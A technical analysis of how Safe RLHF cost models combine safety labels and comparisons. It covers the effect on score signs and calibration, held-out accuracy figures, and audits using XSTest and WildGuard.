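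In the example, B's label now counts once for each comparison that acts on B. The balance becomes $\sigma(-0.9-C)=\sigma(C)$, so $-0.9-C=C$ and B settles at −0.45, half of A's score. The number of responses doesn't affect this result, because each extra comparison adds another copy of the label.

A training script can differ from the published formula. If it groups responses by prompt and counts each label once, comparisons get extra weight that the formula does not give them, so a developer should check how the script averages the two terms.

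Even with labels counted once, the example depends on keeping A at −0.9, and nothing in the loss keeps it there. A's own label and the comparison with B both push A's score down. If both scores can move, the loss keeps falling as both become more negative and the gap between them widens.

A score of −0.9 is also unusually close to zero for a safe response. Liu, Zheng and Sun scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts and found an average cost of +10.6 for a model without safety training and −11.6 for one trained with Safe RLHF. With five responses and labels counted once, B stays below zero whenever A scores below −1.1.

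### A limit on what the ranking term can do

The same reasoning works for any number of responses. Suppose training can adjust each response's score freely. Write $p_i$ for the share of labels that call response $i$ unsafe, and $q_{ij}$ for the share of comparisons in which annotators judge $i$ more harmful than $j$. Setting the derivative of the printed loss with respect to $C_i$ to zero gives

$$(K-1)\,\big[\sigma(C_i)-p_i\big]=\sum_{j\neq i}\big[q_{ij}-\sigma(C_i-C_j)\big]$$

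The left side measures how far the predicted probability is from the label frequency, and the right side adds up the pulls from the comparisons.

Now suppose that the scores respect the ranking, so that whichever response annotators usually judge more harmful has at least as high a score. If $i$ is the more harmful of a pair, $\sigma(C_i-C_j)$ is at least 1/2 and $q_{ij}$ is at most 1. If $i$ is the less harmful, $q_{ij}$ is at most 1/2 and $\sigma(C_i-C_j)$ is at least 0. Either way the bracket is at most 1/2. There are $K-1$ brackets, so

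$$\sigma(C_i)\le p_i+\tfrac12$$

For a response that annotators always label safe, $p_i$ is 0. Its predicted probability of being unsafe can't exceed 50%, and its score can't settle above zero.

When annotators are unanimous, the assumption about the ranking is unnecessary. If the highest-scoring safe response had a positive score, lowering that score would reduce the loss, so the model would not be at its optimum. Under the labelling rules, any response less harmful than a safe one is also safe, so it scores no higher than this one. Each comparison with a less harmful response therefore pushes the score up with a strength of at most 1/2, while each copy of the safe label pushes it down with a strength of more than 1/2. Comparisons with more harmful responses also push it down.

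If the ranking term has weight $r$ relative to the label term, it can raise a predicted probability by at most $r/2$ above the label frequency, which is 10 percentage points at $r=0.2$. With labels counted once, each response has $K-1$ comparisons and one label, so $r=K-1$. For five responses the limit is 2, which does not constrain the prediction because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Contested labels

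A limit of 50 percentage points leaves room for error when some annotators call a response unsafe. Suppose 40% of labels call B unsafe, and annotators always rank it as more harmful than A, whose score is −2. Labels alone would put B at −0.41. With the comparison included, the balance is

$$\sigma(C)-0.4=\sigma(-2-C)$$

and B settles at about +0.05. The model classifies it as unsafe although 60% of the labels say it is safe.

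If annotators always rank a response as the more harmful of a pair, its score is positive when its share of unsafe labels and the other response's predicted probability of being unsafe add up to more than 50%.

| Labels calling B unsafe | Score of B from labels alone | B crosses zero if A scores above |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | −2.94 |
| 40% | −0.41 | −2.20 |
| 30% | −0.85 | −1.39 |
| 20% | −1.39 | −0.85 |
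| 10% | −2.20 | −0.41 |

So if most labels for B are "safe", its score rises above zero only when A isn't clearly safe either. If A had scored −10, its predicted probability of winning against B would be almost zero, and B would stay very close to −0.41. Adding a clearly unsafe response to the same prompt also helps keep B's score down, because B wins no comparisons against it.

The effect also requires annotators to agree almost completely about the order. In the example, if annotators reverse the order in more than about 2% of comparisons between A and B, B's score falls below zero again. Dai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety 66.53% of the time. If annotators agreed at that rate on every comparison, they would split about 79 to 21, and B's score would settle at −0.51, lower than with its labels alone.

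Annotators can still rank responses almost unanimously while disagreeing about which ones are unsafe. For example, they may all agree that a general description of how shoplifters work is worse than a refusal, but disagree about whether it is bad enough to count as unsafe. The sign of the score is hardest to defend for responses like this.

### What happens to the probabilities

The ranking term distorts the predicted probabilities even when it leaves every sign alone, but the distortion has a regular form. Each comparison pulls one response up exactly as hard as it pulls the other down. Adding the balance equations for all the responses to a prompt makes these pulls cancel, which leaves

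$$\sum_i\sigma(C_i)=\sum_i p_i$$

So the average predicted probability still matches the average share of unsafe labels, and the comparisons only redistribute probability among the responses. In the example, A would settle at −2 without being fixed there if 23% of its labels were "unsafe".

| | Labels calling it unsafe | Predicted probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 12% | −2.00 |
| B | 40% | 51% | +0.05 |
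| Average | 32% | 32% | |

The two terms would agree here only if annotators ranked B as worse in 69% of comparisons. They ranked it as worse every time, so the model exaggerates the difference. Logistic recalibration with a slope of 0.38 and an intercept of −0.43 would restore both label frequencies, but other prompts could need different corrections.

The cancellation also holds across the whole training set for any model that can shift all its scores by a constant. Once such a model converges, its average prediction matches the overall share of unsafe labels, whatever the weight of the ranking term. A large shared offset on the training data would therefore point to unfinished training, a penalty on the scores or a fault in the code, not to the number of comparisons.

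Designers of search and advertising systems have a similar problem, because they need to rank items and predict how often people will click on each one. *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024) describes a conflict between these two objectives when designers combine a ranking loss with a loss on individual items. According to *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (2022), when both losses act on one score, "the meaning of the logit" (the raw score before the sigmoid) "becomes unclear". That paper's model has two outputs, one for "click" and one for "no click", and computes the click probability from their difference.

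Other researchers have changed the ranking loss instead. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) applies it to transformed scores so that both losses reach their minimum at the same point. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) describes CalSoftmax, which uses "virtual candidates", similar to the virtual response in Safe RLHF, to obtain calibrated outputs.

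A regression-compatible loss doesn't guarantee good calibration in practice. *MLPlatt* (2026) compared models trained with this loss against a model trained only to rank and calibrated afterwards. They ranked comparably well, but the models trained with the regression-compatible loss had much higher calibration error, although some were better at separating clicked items from the rest. The test used click data, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for safety labels, but it is a reason to recalibrate a cost model on held-out labels even if its training loss already uses safety labels.

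### The penalty on squared scores

If annotators always label a response safe, the classification term keeps pushing its score down. The predicted probability that the response is unsafe is 0.7% at a score of −5 and 0.005% at −10, but the loss still falls slightly as the score drops further. Without a penalty, no finite score minimizes the loss, so the final score depends on how long training lasts. The example on the page for PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, released by the Safe RLHF team, gives a harmless greeting a score of −10.75. Read literally, that is a 1 in 47,000 chance of being unsafe, which is far more precise than noisy labels could support.

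The penalty that Dai and colleagues add to stabilise training, $\mu$ times the average squared score, provides a resting point. Leaving comparisons aside, a response that annotators always label safe then settles where

$$\sigma(C)=-\mu\,C$$

With $\mu=0.01$, the value used in their later rounds, the score is −3.4 and the predicted probability is 3%. The score would be −1.6 and the probability 16% with $\mu=0.1$, and −0.4 and 40% with $\mu=1$.

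A stronger penalty brings safe scores closer to zero but can't push them above it. The penalty is smallest at zero, so it lowers any positive score, as a safe label does. For two responses that are always labelled safe and always ranked in the same order, the printed loss with $\mu=0.01$ gives scores of about −5.5 and −2.5.

However, the penalty makes the average prediction differ from the average label. Annotators never call either of those two responses unsafe, but the model's predictions for them average 4%. The penalty makes the model overestimate harm on average for a set of mostly safe responses and underestimate it for a set of mostly unsafe ones. It also moves safe responses closer to zero, so a smaller error on a new prompt is enough to flip the sign.

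### Shared weights and new responses

Training can't adjust each of a real cost model's scores separately. Dai and colleagues use a language model with 7 billion parameters, and a change that lowers one response's score also alters many others. Training minimises the total loss over all responses, so a response's score can stay above zero even though lowering that score alone would reduce the loss.

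The ranking term can then spread an error from one response to another. Suppose annotators label responses A and B safe and rank B as more harmful, but the network wrongly gives A a score of +1 because A resembles harmful text. If A stays at +1, the printed loss is lowest when B scores +0.5, although B's label alone would push B's score far below zero. The earlier limit doesn't apply because the two scores no longer match the ranking.

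Shared weights can cause the same problem as contested labels, even when annotators agree completely. If the network can't distinguish six safe responses from four unsafe ones, it must give all ten about the same score. Together they then affect the loss like one response with 40% unsafe labels, and comparisons with slightly milder responses can push all ten scores above zero. Pandit and colleagues report from a human audit that a Safe RLHF cost model gave positive scores to many safe responses. Confusion between similar-looking texts could produce that result even without an imbalance between comparisons and labels.

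The loss contains no label term for a held-out response, so nothing in the derivation limits its score. The cost model may learn from comparisons about theft that more detail means more harm, and then score a detailed but harmless recipe above zero. It could also learn this from labels on the same theft responses, so removing the ranking term would not necessarily help.

A developer who finds safe held-out responses above zero can narrow down the cause by scoring the training responses. If unanimously safe training responses also score above zero, the likely causes are a network that can't separate them from unsafe ones, unfinished training, or code that weights the labels differently from the printed loss. If they score below zero, the model has fitted its training labels but doesn't generalise correctly to the held-out responses.

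## Held-out test sets and training ablations

Dai and colleagues tested their cost models on held-out safety labels and held-out comparisons. They did this in each of three training rounds, and again for a unified model trained on data from all three rounds, which they used to evaluate their chatbots.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign accuracy | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
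| Ranking accuracy | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |

Sign accuracy is higher than ranking accuracy throughout, probably because many comparisons involve two responses with the same label, which are harder to tell apart than a safe response and an unsafe one. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, so a developer who tracks only ranking accuracy can miss a drop in sign accuracy. From the first round to the second, sign accuracy fell by 11 points while ranking accuracy rose by 1.6.

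The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because even with only 200 independent test responses per round, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. The rise of 1.3 points from the second round to the third could easily be due to chance, even with 1,000 responses per round.

### Why sign accuracy may have fallen

Dai and colleagues tested each model on data from its own round, so both the model and the test changed from round to round. In the first round, the responses came from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model that gave harmful answers about as often as harmless ones. In later rounds, they came from the chatbot from the previous round, which was harmful much less often. The team also adjusted the mix of ordinary and safety-related prompts each round, and from the second round it added prompts that researchers had written to make the latest chatbot misbehave.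 It introduced the penalty on squared scores in the second round as well.

The penalty is the least likely cause, because it pulls scores towards zero without changing their sign. Harder test data seems more plausible, since prompts that get past a safety-trained chatbot's defenses may draw out subtler harms than Alpaca-7B's open compliance. Confirming this would require testing all three models on all three test sets, which the published figures don't cover. If the first model also scored about 85% on the second round's data, the data would be harder, whereas a score of 95% would mean the second model is worse.

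If each round supplied a third of the unified model's test data, the three separate models would average 88.7% on the same mix, about 3 points better than the unified model. Annotators may have drawn the line between safe and unsafe differently in different rounds, so that only a model trained on a single round could follow that round's line. The pooled training set may also have been too small or too varied.

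Noisy labels limit how high any cost model can score. If annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate on every response, the 82% agreement on safety labels in BeaverTails implies an error rate of about 10%. A cost model with every sign right would match a single annotator's labels about 90% of the time, and one that matched 86% of the time would have about 95% of its signs right.

The first round's 95.62% is above that ceiling. Either that round's labels were more consistent than those in BeaverTails, or the annotators' mistakes followed patterns that the model could learn. If the later rounds had noisier labels, part of the fall in sign accuracy would come from the labels rather than the model.

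### What the missing measures could hide

The published results give no unsafe recall, false alarm rate or ECE for the cost models. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the third-round model mostly missed unsafe responses or mostly flagged safe ones. The possible range depends on the base rate. For a sign accuracy of 85.88%, the extremes are:

| Share of test responses that are unsafe | Recall if every error is a miss | False alarm rate if every error is a false alarm |
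|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 28% |
| 30% | 53% | 20% |
| 15% | 6% | 17% |

At a base rate of 15% unsafe responses, a model that scored every response below zero would be 85% accurate, almost the same as the third-round model. The first-round result is easier to interpret. If half of its test responses were unsafe, the model caught at least 91% of them and wrongly flagged at most 9% of the safe ones.

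These figures provide little information about calibration. A model with 86% sign accuracy could give every response a predicted probability near 14% or 86%, which would match its error rate, or near 0.1% or 99.9%, which would be overconfident.

### Adding safety labels to a ranking model

A comparison in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) changed fewer things at once. Meta trained a safety reward model with and without an extra loss on safety labels and tested both versions on the same held-out data. Unlike a cost model, both versions give safer responses higher scores, and a score below zero means a response is unsafe.

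Annotators wrote prompts, many of them adversarial, chose the better of two responses and labelled each response as safe or unsafe. One response was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Overall, 44% of the responses were unsafe. The team left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

| | Without the label loss | With the label loss |
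|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recall at zero | 73.0% | 90.4% |
| Ranking accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Ranking accuracy, one safe and one unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Ranking accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Ranking accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |

The label loss cut the share of missed unsafe responses from 27.0% to 9.6%, but overall ranking accuracy rose by less than a point because it is largely insensitive to this change. In 82% of the pairs, both responses belong on the same side of zero, so ranking them correctly doesn't test the boundary. The other 18% test only whether the safe response scores higher than the unsafe one, which was already true for 93% of those pairs with the first model.

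The first model's recall of 73.0% depends partly on the arbitrary position of its zero. Subtracting a constant from every score would have made the same model catch more unsafe responses but also raise more false alarms. The ablation does not include a false alarm rate for either version, so some of the gain in recall could have come from a general shift towards "unsafe", which would have produced new mistakes on safe responses.

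A fairer test would adjust the ranking-only model's threshold until its false alarm rate matched the other model's, then compare recall. If the gap closed, a single offset would have been enough. If it remained, the labels would have had an effect that no single offset can reproduce, such as making scores comparable across prompts.

Touvron and colleagues also describe their reward models as well calibrated with human preferences, but in a looser sense. They asked three annotators to rate each answer on a seven-point scale and found that average scores rose with the ratings. Adding 5 to every score would not change this trend, so it doesn't show whether the sign of a score is correct.

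### The cut that Meta used in training

Touvron and colleagues set the safety threshold for reinforcement learning at a sigmoid output of 0.15 instead of 0.5. This corresponds to a score of +1.73 on a cost model's scale, so a response counts as unsafe only if its predicted probability of being unsafe is at least 85%. At this threshold, precision was 89% and recall was 55% on the held-out safety data.

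If 44% of the test responses were unsafe, as in the full dataset, these figures imply a false alarm rate of about 5% and an overall accuracy of about 77%. At this threshold, the model missed almost half of the unsafe responses. Its recall was 35 points lower than the 90.4% at a threshold of zero, assuming that both figures describe similar versions of the model.

The precision also allows a rough check on the probabilities. The model gives every response beyond this cut at least an 85% chance of being unsafe, so if it is calibrated, at least 85% of those responses should be unsafe. The observed 89% passes this check. But the check covers only one end of the scale, and an overconfident model whose predictions there averaged 98% would also pass.

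Missed responses mattered because the cutoff helped determine which of two models supplied the reward. The safety model supplied it if the response scored below the cutoff or if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw out unsafe answers. Otherwise, the helpfulness model supplied it. If an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt had a safety score of 0.3, it would therefore have been rewarded only for helpfulness, although the safety model estimated a 70% chance that it was unsafe.

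Changes to the ranking loss can also distort the probabilities. Touvron and colleagues changed the helpfulness model's loss to require a larger gap between two scores when annotators had a stronger preference. Ranking accuracy rose from 62.5% to about 63%, but the scores split towards the two extremes, more so when the required gap was larger. In a cost model, the same change could make the implied probabilities more extreme without adding any information about which responses are safe. They recommended further work on reward calibration because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

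### A plain classifier as the cost signal

Dai and colleagues also trained a chatbot with a plain safety classifier in place of the cost model, using the classifier's score before the sigmoid as the cost. GPT-4 compared the chatbot's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. Training with the classifier improved harmlessness much less than training with the cost model did.

This result concerns how useful the scores are in training. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when it scores better than the alternatives, so training depends on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about theft with either a few vague hints or a complete plan, and annotators label both unsafe. A classifier trained only on labels gets little signal to separate them and might give both a cost of 4. A cost model trained on both labels and comparisons might give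 the hints 2 and the plan 6. Both models have the right signs, but only the second rewards the chatbot for moving from the plan to the hints.

The classifier could be better calibrated than the cost model. If annotators label both kinds of response unsafe 98% of the time, the correct cost is about 4 for each, rather than the cost model's 2 and 6. The scale of the scores could also have affected the result, since larger costs count for more against helpfulness and change λ faster. GPT-4 judged only the finished answers, so its verdicts don't measure how often either model's scores matched a safety label.

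In another experiment, Dai and colleagues replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed weight on cost and tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. None did as well as Safe RLHF. Those runs changed only the weight on the cost score, so they don't test the position of zero either.

A direct test would be to train three cost models on the same data, one using only labels, one using only comparisons and one using both, and compare their signs with the same held-out labels. The comparison-only model would first need an intercept fitted to a separate set of labels, because its zero point is arbitrary and would otherwise mostly determine its result. The test would also help evaluate Pandit and colleagues' choice to drop the ranking term.

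### Setting the cut from comparisons or from labels

Robot control researchers have come closer to isolating the choice of cut. In safe offline reinforcement learning, developers train a robot's policy only on recordings of past runs. Each run accumulates a cost, for example for entering hazards or exceeding a speed limit, and counts as unsafe if the total exceeds a budget. The run corresponds to the chatbot's response, and whether it exceeds the budget corresponds to the safety label.

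In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) used 15 simulated tasks. For each task, they trained a scorer on 1,000 comparisons between short clips, with a Bradley-Terry loss and no safety labels. They averaged the scores over each whole run, kept the runs that scored above a cutoff, and trained a policy to imitate them. A task counted as safe if the policy's average cost stayed within the budget.

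| Which runs the policy imitated | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|
| All of them | 2 of 15 |
| Those above a cut set from held-out comparisons | 4 of 15 |
| Those above a cut set with 200 safety labels | 12 of 15 |
| Those that were actually safe, with every run labelled | 12 of 15 |

Haroon and Fleming set their label-free cutoff above 90% of the scores of the runs that had supplied the less safe clip in held-out comparisons. This cutoff failed on every speed-limited task in which safe runs were rare.

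This may be because the clips came from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of runs. On a task with a hopping robot, only 11% of all runs were within budget, so more than half of the lowest-cost quarter was unsafe. The "safer" clip in a comparison could therefore easily come from an unsafe run, and a threshold that excluded most of the runs that lost comparisons could still admit many unsafe ones.

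Both cuts came from the same scorer, so the gap between 4 and 12 tasks is good evidence that comparisons can produce a good ranking and still leave the threshold in the wrong place. Another rule might have done better than the 90% rule, but finding it would have required labels.

Haroon and Fleming used a statistical test to choose the labelled cut. They drew 200 runs at random, labelled them and tried 12 cuts in a fixed order, starting with one that kept the top 15% of runs and gradually keeping more. At each cut they tested whether more than 25% of the kept runs were unsafe. They stopped at the first cut that failed and used the last one that had passed. The fixed order matters because an evaluator who tries 12 cuts and reports the best may have picked one that did well by chance. Under this procedure, the chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%.

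If even the strictest cut failed, the procedure certified nothing and instead kept a share of the runs no larger than a cautious estimate of the share that were safe. It certified a cut on only 4 of the 15 tasks, so most of the 12 successes relied on this fallback. Few of the 200 labelled runs lie above a strict cut, and in the certified cases there were between 28 and 42. With 28 labels and a large pool of runs, a cut passes the test only if at most 3 of the labelled runs above it are unsafe.

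A developer could apply the same test to a cost model by labelling a random sample of responses and checking what share of those scoring below a cutoff are unsafe. The guarantee would cover only the pool the sample came from. It would also depend on correct labels. When Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30% of the comparisons, the rate of false certificates stayed at or below 10%, but the labels in their calibration sample were correct. All their labels came from the simulator's cost function, so no run was ambiguous in the way that a strongly worded political opinion is.

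A well-placed threshold didn't guarantee a safe policy. On the task with a swimming robot, only 14.5% of the kept runs were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 59, against a budget of 20. Policies trained only on safe runs also exceeded the budget on 3 tasks. Counting safe policies is therefore an indirect way to judge a threshold, and it is most informative when only the threshold changes, as in the comparison between the two thresholds.

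### Learning safety from labels alone

Comparisons added little once labels were available. When Haroon and Fleming trained a classifier on 200 labelled runs and no comparisons, it was safe on 11 of the 15 tasks, against 12 for the scorer with the labelled cut. With 50, 100 and 400 labels, the classifier was safe on 11, 12 and 13 tasks respectively. The main advantage of comparisons was that they left the labels free for checking the result.

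Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) compared several uses of labels on 38 simulated control and driving tasks in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. Their method, PreSa, has no cost model and learns a policy directly from safety labels and from comparisons of how well each run does the task. They also adapted Safe RLHF by training a reward model and a cost model and passing both to an existing offline method.

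| Method | Tasks with average cost below the limit |
|---|---|
| Adapted Safe RLHF | 11 of 38 |
| Imitating only segments labelled safe | 21 of 38 |
| Binary alignment | 28 of 38 |
| PreSa | 31 of 38 |

Binary alignment combines the two kinds of feedback into one label, which is positive only if a segment is both safe and preferred. Its policies were safe but earned almost no reward on many tasks. The adapted Safe RLHF earned more on average than PreSa but often exceeded the cost limit. Gong and colleagues argue that errors in learned costs accumulate over long runs. A chatbot's response gets a single score, so this weakness may not carry over to language models.

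A smaller ablation bears more directly on the dispute over the ranking term. Gong and colleagues retrained the cost model in the adapted Safe RLHF on labels alone, without the ranking term, for two tasks. Average cost, on a scale where values above 1 exceed the limit, fell from 1.65 to 1.52 on one task and rose from 0.87 to 1.19 on the other. With only two tasks and opposite results, the experiment doesn't settle whether the ranking term helps or hurts. It also measures the policy's behaviour rather than the cost model's signs.

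Wrong labels had a more consistent effect. When Gong and colleagues flipped 10% of the safety labels at random, average cost under the adapted Safe RLHF rose on all four tasks tested, from 0.87 to 1.21 on one and from 1.65 to 3.15 on another. With enough data, random flips should not change where a classifier's score crosses zero. They turn a true label frequency of 90% into 82% but leave 50% at 50%, so scores shrink toward zero without changing sign. The policies may have performed worse because training used the size of the predicted costs as well as their signs, or because 10,000 pairs of segments were too few to average out the noise.

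## Fresh human judgments on borderline responses

Held-out labels usually come from the same annotators and guidelines as the training labels. Pandit and colleagues ran a more independent check by having human experts judge new responses. They compared these judgments with the outputs of the Safe RLHF cost model and their own CS-RLHF cost model, which they train only on safety labels. The Safe RLHF model did far worse than its published sign accuracy of about 86%, possibly because of how its scores were converted for the comparison.

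### An audit of 1,000 prompts

One chatbot trained with Safe RLHF and another with CS-RLHF each answered 1,000 prompts. Both cost models scored all the responses from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 counts as unsafe. The results are the experts' verdicts on the responses that each cost model classified as safe.

| Responses from | Cost model | Classified as safe | Experts agreed | Share agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
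| Safe RLHF chatbot | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 91% |
| Safe RLHF chatbot | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 91% |
| CS-RLHF chatbot | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 94% |
| CS-RLHF chatbot | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 94% |

The two models have similar results in the last column, which covers only the responses they passed and so leaves out the safe responses they flagged. Experts confirmed at least 714 of the first chatbot's responses as safe, and the Safe RLHF model passed 86 of them, or at most 12%. It flagged the rest, at least 628, and passed 8 unsafe responses, so its sign accuracy was at most 36%. It passed at most 26% of the second chatbot's safe responses, and its sign accuracy on that chatbot's responses was also at most 36%.

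High agreement is also easy to reach when most responses are safe. Experts rejected 72 of the first chatbot's responses that CS-RLHF had passed, so between 714 and 928 of the 1,000 were safe. If 928 were safe, a model that passed responses at random would have agreed with the experts on about 93% of the responses it passed.

CS-RLHF made the opposite mistake, passing unsafe responses, more often than the Safe RLHF model did. At most 286 of the first chatbot's responses were unsafe, and CS-RLHF passed 72 of them, so it missed at least 25%. The Safe RLHF model missed between 3% and 11%. On the second chatbot's responses, CS-RLHF missed at least 35% of the unsafe ones, and the Safe RLHF model missed between 8% and 23%.

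An earlier version of the paper reports a similar pattern in a smaller audit of 100 prompts. The Safe RLHF model passed 11 of the first chatbot's responses and 29 of the second's, while CS-RLHF passed 76 and 92.

### What the XSTest scores count

XSTest is a set of 450 prompts for finding models that react to alarming words. Of these, 250 are harmless, such as a question about killing time at an airport, and 200 are harmful. Pandit and colleagues combine the two parts into one score:

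$$0.7\times\frac{\text{correct on harmless prompts}}{250}+0.3\times\frac{\text{correct on harmful prompts}}{200}$$

| Responses from | Judge | Correct, harmless | Correct, harmful | Weighted score | Correct out of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF chatbot | Safe RLHF | 18 | 14 | 0.07 | 7% |
| Safe RLHF chatbot | CS-RLHF | 225 | 187 | 0.91 | 92% |
| Safe RLHF chatbot | Human experts | 221 | 179 | 0.89 | 89% |
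| CS-RLHF chatbot | Safe RLHF | 86 | 51 | 0.32 | 30% |
| CS-RLHF chatbot | CS-RLHF | 241 | 193 | 0.96 | 96% |
| CS-RLHF chatbot | Human experts | 225 | 191 | 0.92 | 92% |

The weights explain why the Safe RLHF model's second score is 0.32 although it was correct on 137 of 450 prompts, or 30%.

If "correct" on a harmful prompt meant "flagged as unsafe", flagging nearly everything would not explain a score as low as 0.07. A model that flagged every prompt would get all 200 harmful prompts right and score 0.30. To score 0.07, it would have to flag harmless prompts and pass harmful ones, and reversing all its verdicts would make it 93% accurate.

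The paper's examples suggest another reading, that the "correct" column for harmful prompts probably counts responses the judge classified as safe. In one example, a user asks for a good place to commit a murder, the chatbot refuses, and CS-RLHF gives the refusal a score of 0.08, which is the right result for a harmless response to a harmful prompt. On this reading, the Safe RLHF model flagged 93% of the first chatbot's responses and 70% of the second's, close to the 91% and 77% it flagged in the audit.

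If so, a model that passed every response would get a perfect XSTest score of 1, so the score doesn't measure accuracy. That would explain how CS-RLHF outscored the human experts. It passed 412 of the first chatbot's responses and the experts passed 400, so it passed at least 12 that the experts considered unsafe. The Safe RLHF model's result is still poor, because it passed only 32.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, use XSTest to test rankings instead. Their benchmark, RewardBench, includes 250 XSTest pairs in which the model should prefer an answer and 154 in which it should prefer a refusal. Only the second kind suits a cost model, because answering a harmless question and refusing to answer it are both harmless. Neither kind checks the zero point, because both test only ranking.

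### Does 0.5 correspond to a score of zero?

The Safe RLHF cost model's scores have no fixed range, so Pandit and colleagues must have converted them to the 0-to-1 scale. They do not state how, or which released version of the model they used. A sigmoid would map zero to 0.5, so a score's original sign would still show in whether it fell above or below 0.5, but the scores in the paper are hard to reconcile with a plain sigmoid.

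The lowest Safe RLHF score among the paper's examples is 0.586, for a list of ways to pass time at an airport. Undoing a sigmoid gives a raw score of +0.35. By contrast, the harmless greeting scores −10.75 in the PKU-Alignment example and −7.66 with the unified model, on that model's own PKU-Alignment page. A sigmoid would turn even −7.66 into 0.0005.

A greeting is an easier case than a question about killing time, so this comparison proves little on its own. The Safe RLHF model's score for the refusal to suggest a place for a murder is stranger. It gives that refusal 0.985, a raw score of about +4.2, yet Dai and colleagues illustrate their labelling method with a refusal to explain how to become a serial killer, which they label harmless.

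Several mistakes could raise the scores. Suppose the raw scores ran from −30 to +10 and someone rescaled them evenly to run from 0 to 1. Then 0.5 would correspond to −10, and a clearly safe response with a raw score of −8 would come out at 0.55. Someone could also read the score at the wrong token. The model computes a score at every token, or piece of a word, but only the last one counts. In the greeting example, the unified model's score at the second token is +0.83, which is on the unsafe side. Leaving out the fixed opening text that the model expects could also change its scores. Applying a sigmoid twice does not explain the high scores, because the result could never exceed 0.73.

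In a third test, the most informative one, Pandit and colleagues ran both cost models on 1,000 examples from a Safe RLHF test set, using the dataset's own labels. For this comparison, they trained CS-RLHF on the matching training set.

| Cost model | Safe responses passed | Unsafe responses flagged | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 | 57.8% |
| CS-RLHF | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 | 97.0% |

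Flagging every response as unsafe would have given a sign accuracy of 53.4%. With this mix of labels, a model with 86% sign accuracy could have a false alarm rate of at most 30%, but the Safe RLHF model's rate was 91%. Different labelling rules are unlikely to explain this gap because the labels came from the Safe RLHF project, although its dataset has changed between releases.

A good model with a badly placed cutoff would produce the same result. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe responses form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that a cutoff halfway between them is 86% accurate. If someone lowers the cutoff until 91% of safe responses fall above it, the model catches 99.97% of unsafe responses. It would miss about 0.1 of the 534 unsafe responses in this test set, and the Safe RLHF model missed none. So the published accuracy and the new test result could come from the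 same model with two different cutoffs.

This does not show whether the conversion moved the cut or the model's own zero was wrong on these responses. The ranking term is an unlikely cause, because comparisons between responses cannot shift all the scores together. Pandit and colleagues blame sensitivity to keywords, which could explain why a refusal that mentions violence scores higher than advice about an airport. But nearly all their examples contain alarming words, so keyword sensitivity can't be separated from a general shift. Changing "killing time" to "spending time" and scoring the answer again would help distinguish the two.

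The raw scores would answer most of the question. An evaluator could first check that the model reproduces the published score for the greeting, then count how many raw scores fall above and below zero. The area under the curve would show how well the model separates safe from unsafe responses, and the conversion wouldn't affect it as long as the scores stayed in the same order. Until someone does this, the audit is good evidence that 0.5 was a poor cutoff on the converted scale, but weak evidence that zero is a poor cutoff on the original scale.

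### How far to trust the experts' labels

Pandit and colleagues built CS-RLHF, one of the two models they compared, and the earlier audit gave it an advantage by drawing prompts from the dataset they had made for it. Pandit and colleagues label any response unsafe if it contains information that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's stated purpose, whereas Dai and colleagues use the checklist of 14 harm categories.

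The new rule is stricter about information with both good and bad uses. One prompt asks how citizens in a dystopian story could smuggle information past surveillance, and the response suggests secret codes, private networks and messages in bottles. Pandit and colleagues label this response unsafe, though a reader who considers the fictional setting might disagree. A stricter rule produces more unsafe labels, so it would tend to reduce false alarms. Both rules treat a plain refusal as safe.

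Pandit and colleagues partly checked their human verdicts with an outside guard model, WildGuard, which classified responses from four chatbots to 200 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training).

| Chatbot trained with | Safe according to people | Safe according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model and method | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF cost model, CS-RLHF method | 67.5% | 63.5% |
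| CS-RLHF cost model, Safe RLHF method | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF cost model and method | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The human evaluators were slightly more lenient than WildGuard with the first three chatbots and slightly stricter with the last, so these totals don't suggest that the evaluators favoured the full CS-RLHF system. The evaluators and WildGuard may still have disagreed about individual responses, even where their totals were similar.

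The results also depend on the choice of guard model. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues tested several against their own labels. OpenAI's Moderation API caught 5% of the responses labelled unsafe, Llama Guard 59% and Llama Guard 2 87%. These tools were built for different lists of harms, so an evaluator who uses a guard model in place of human judgment also adopts that model's definition of unsafe.

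### What rater agreement implies

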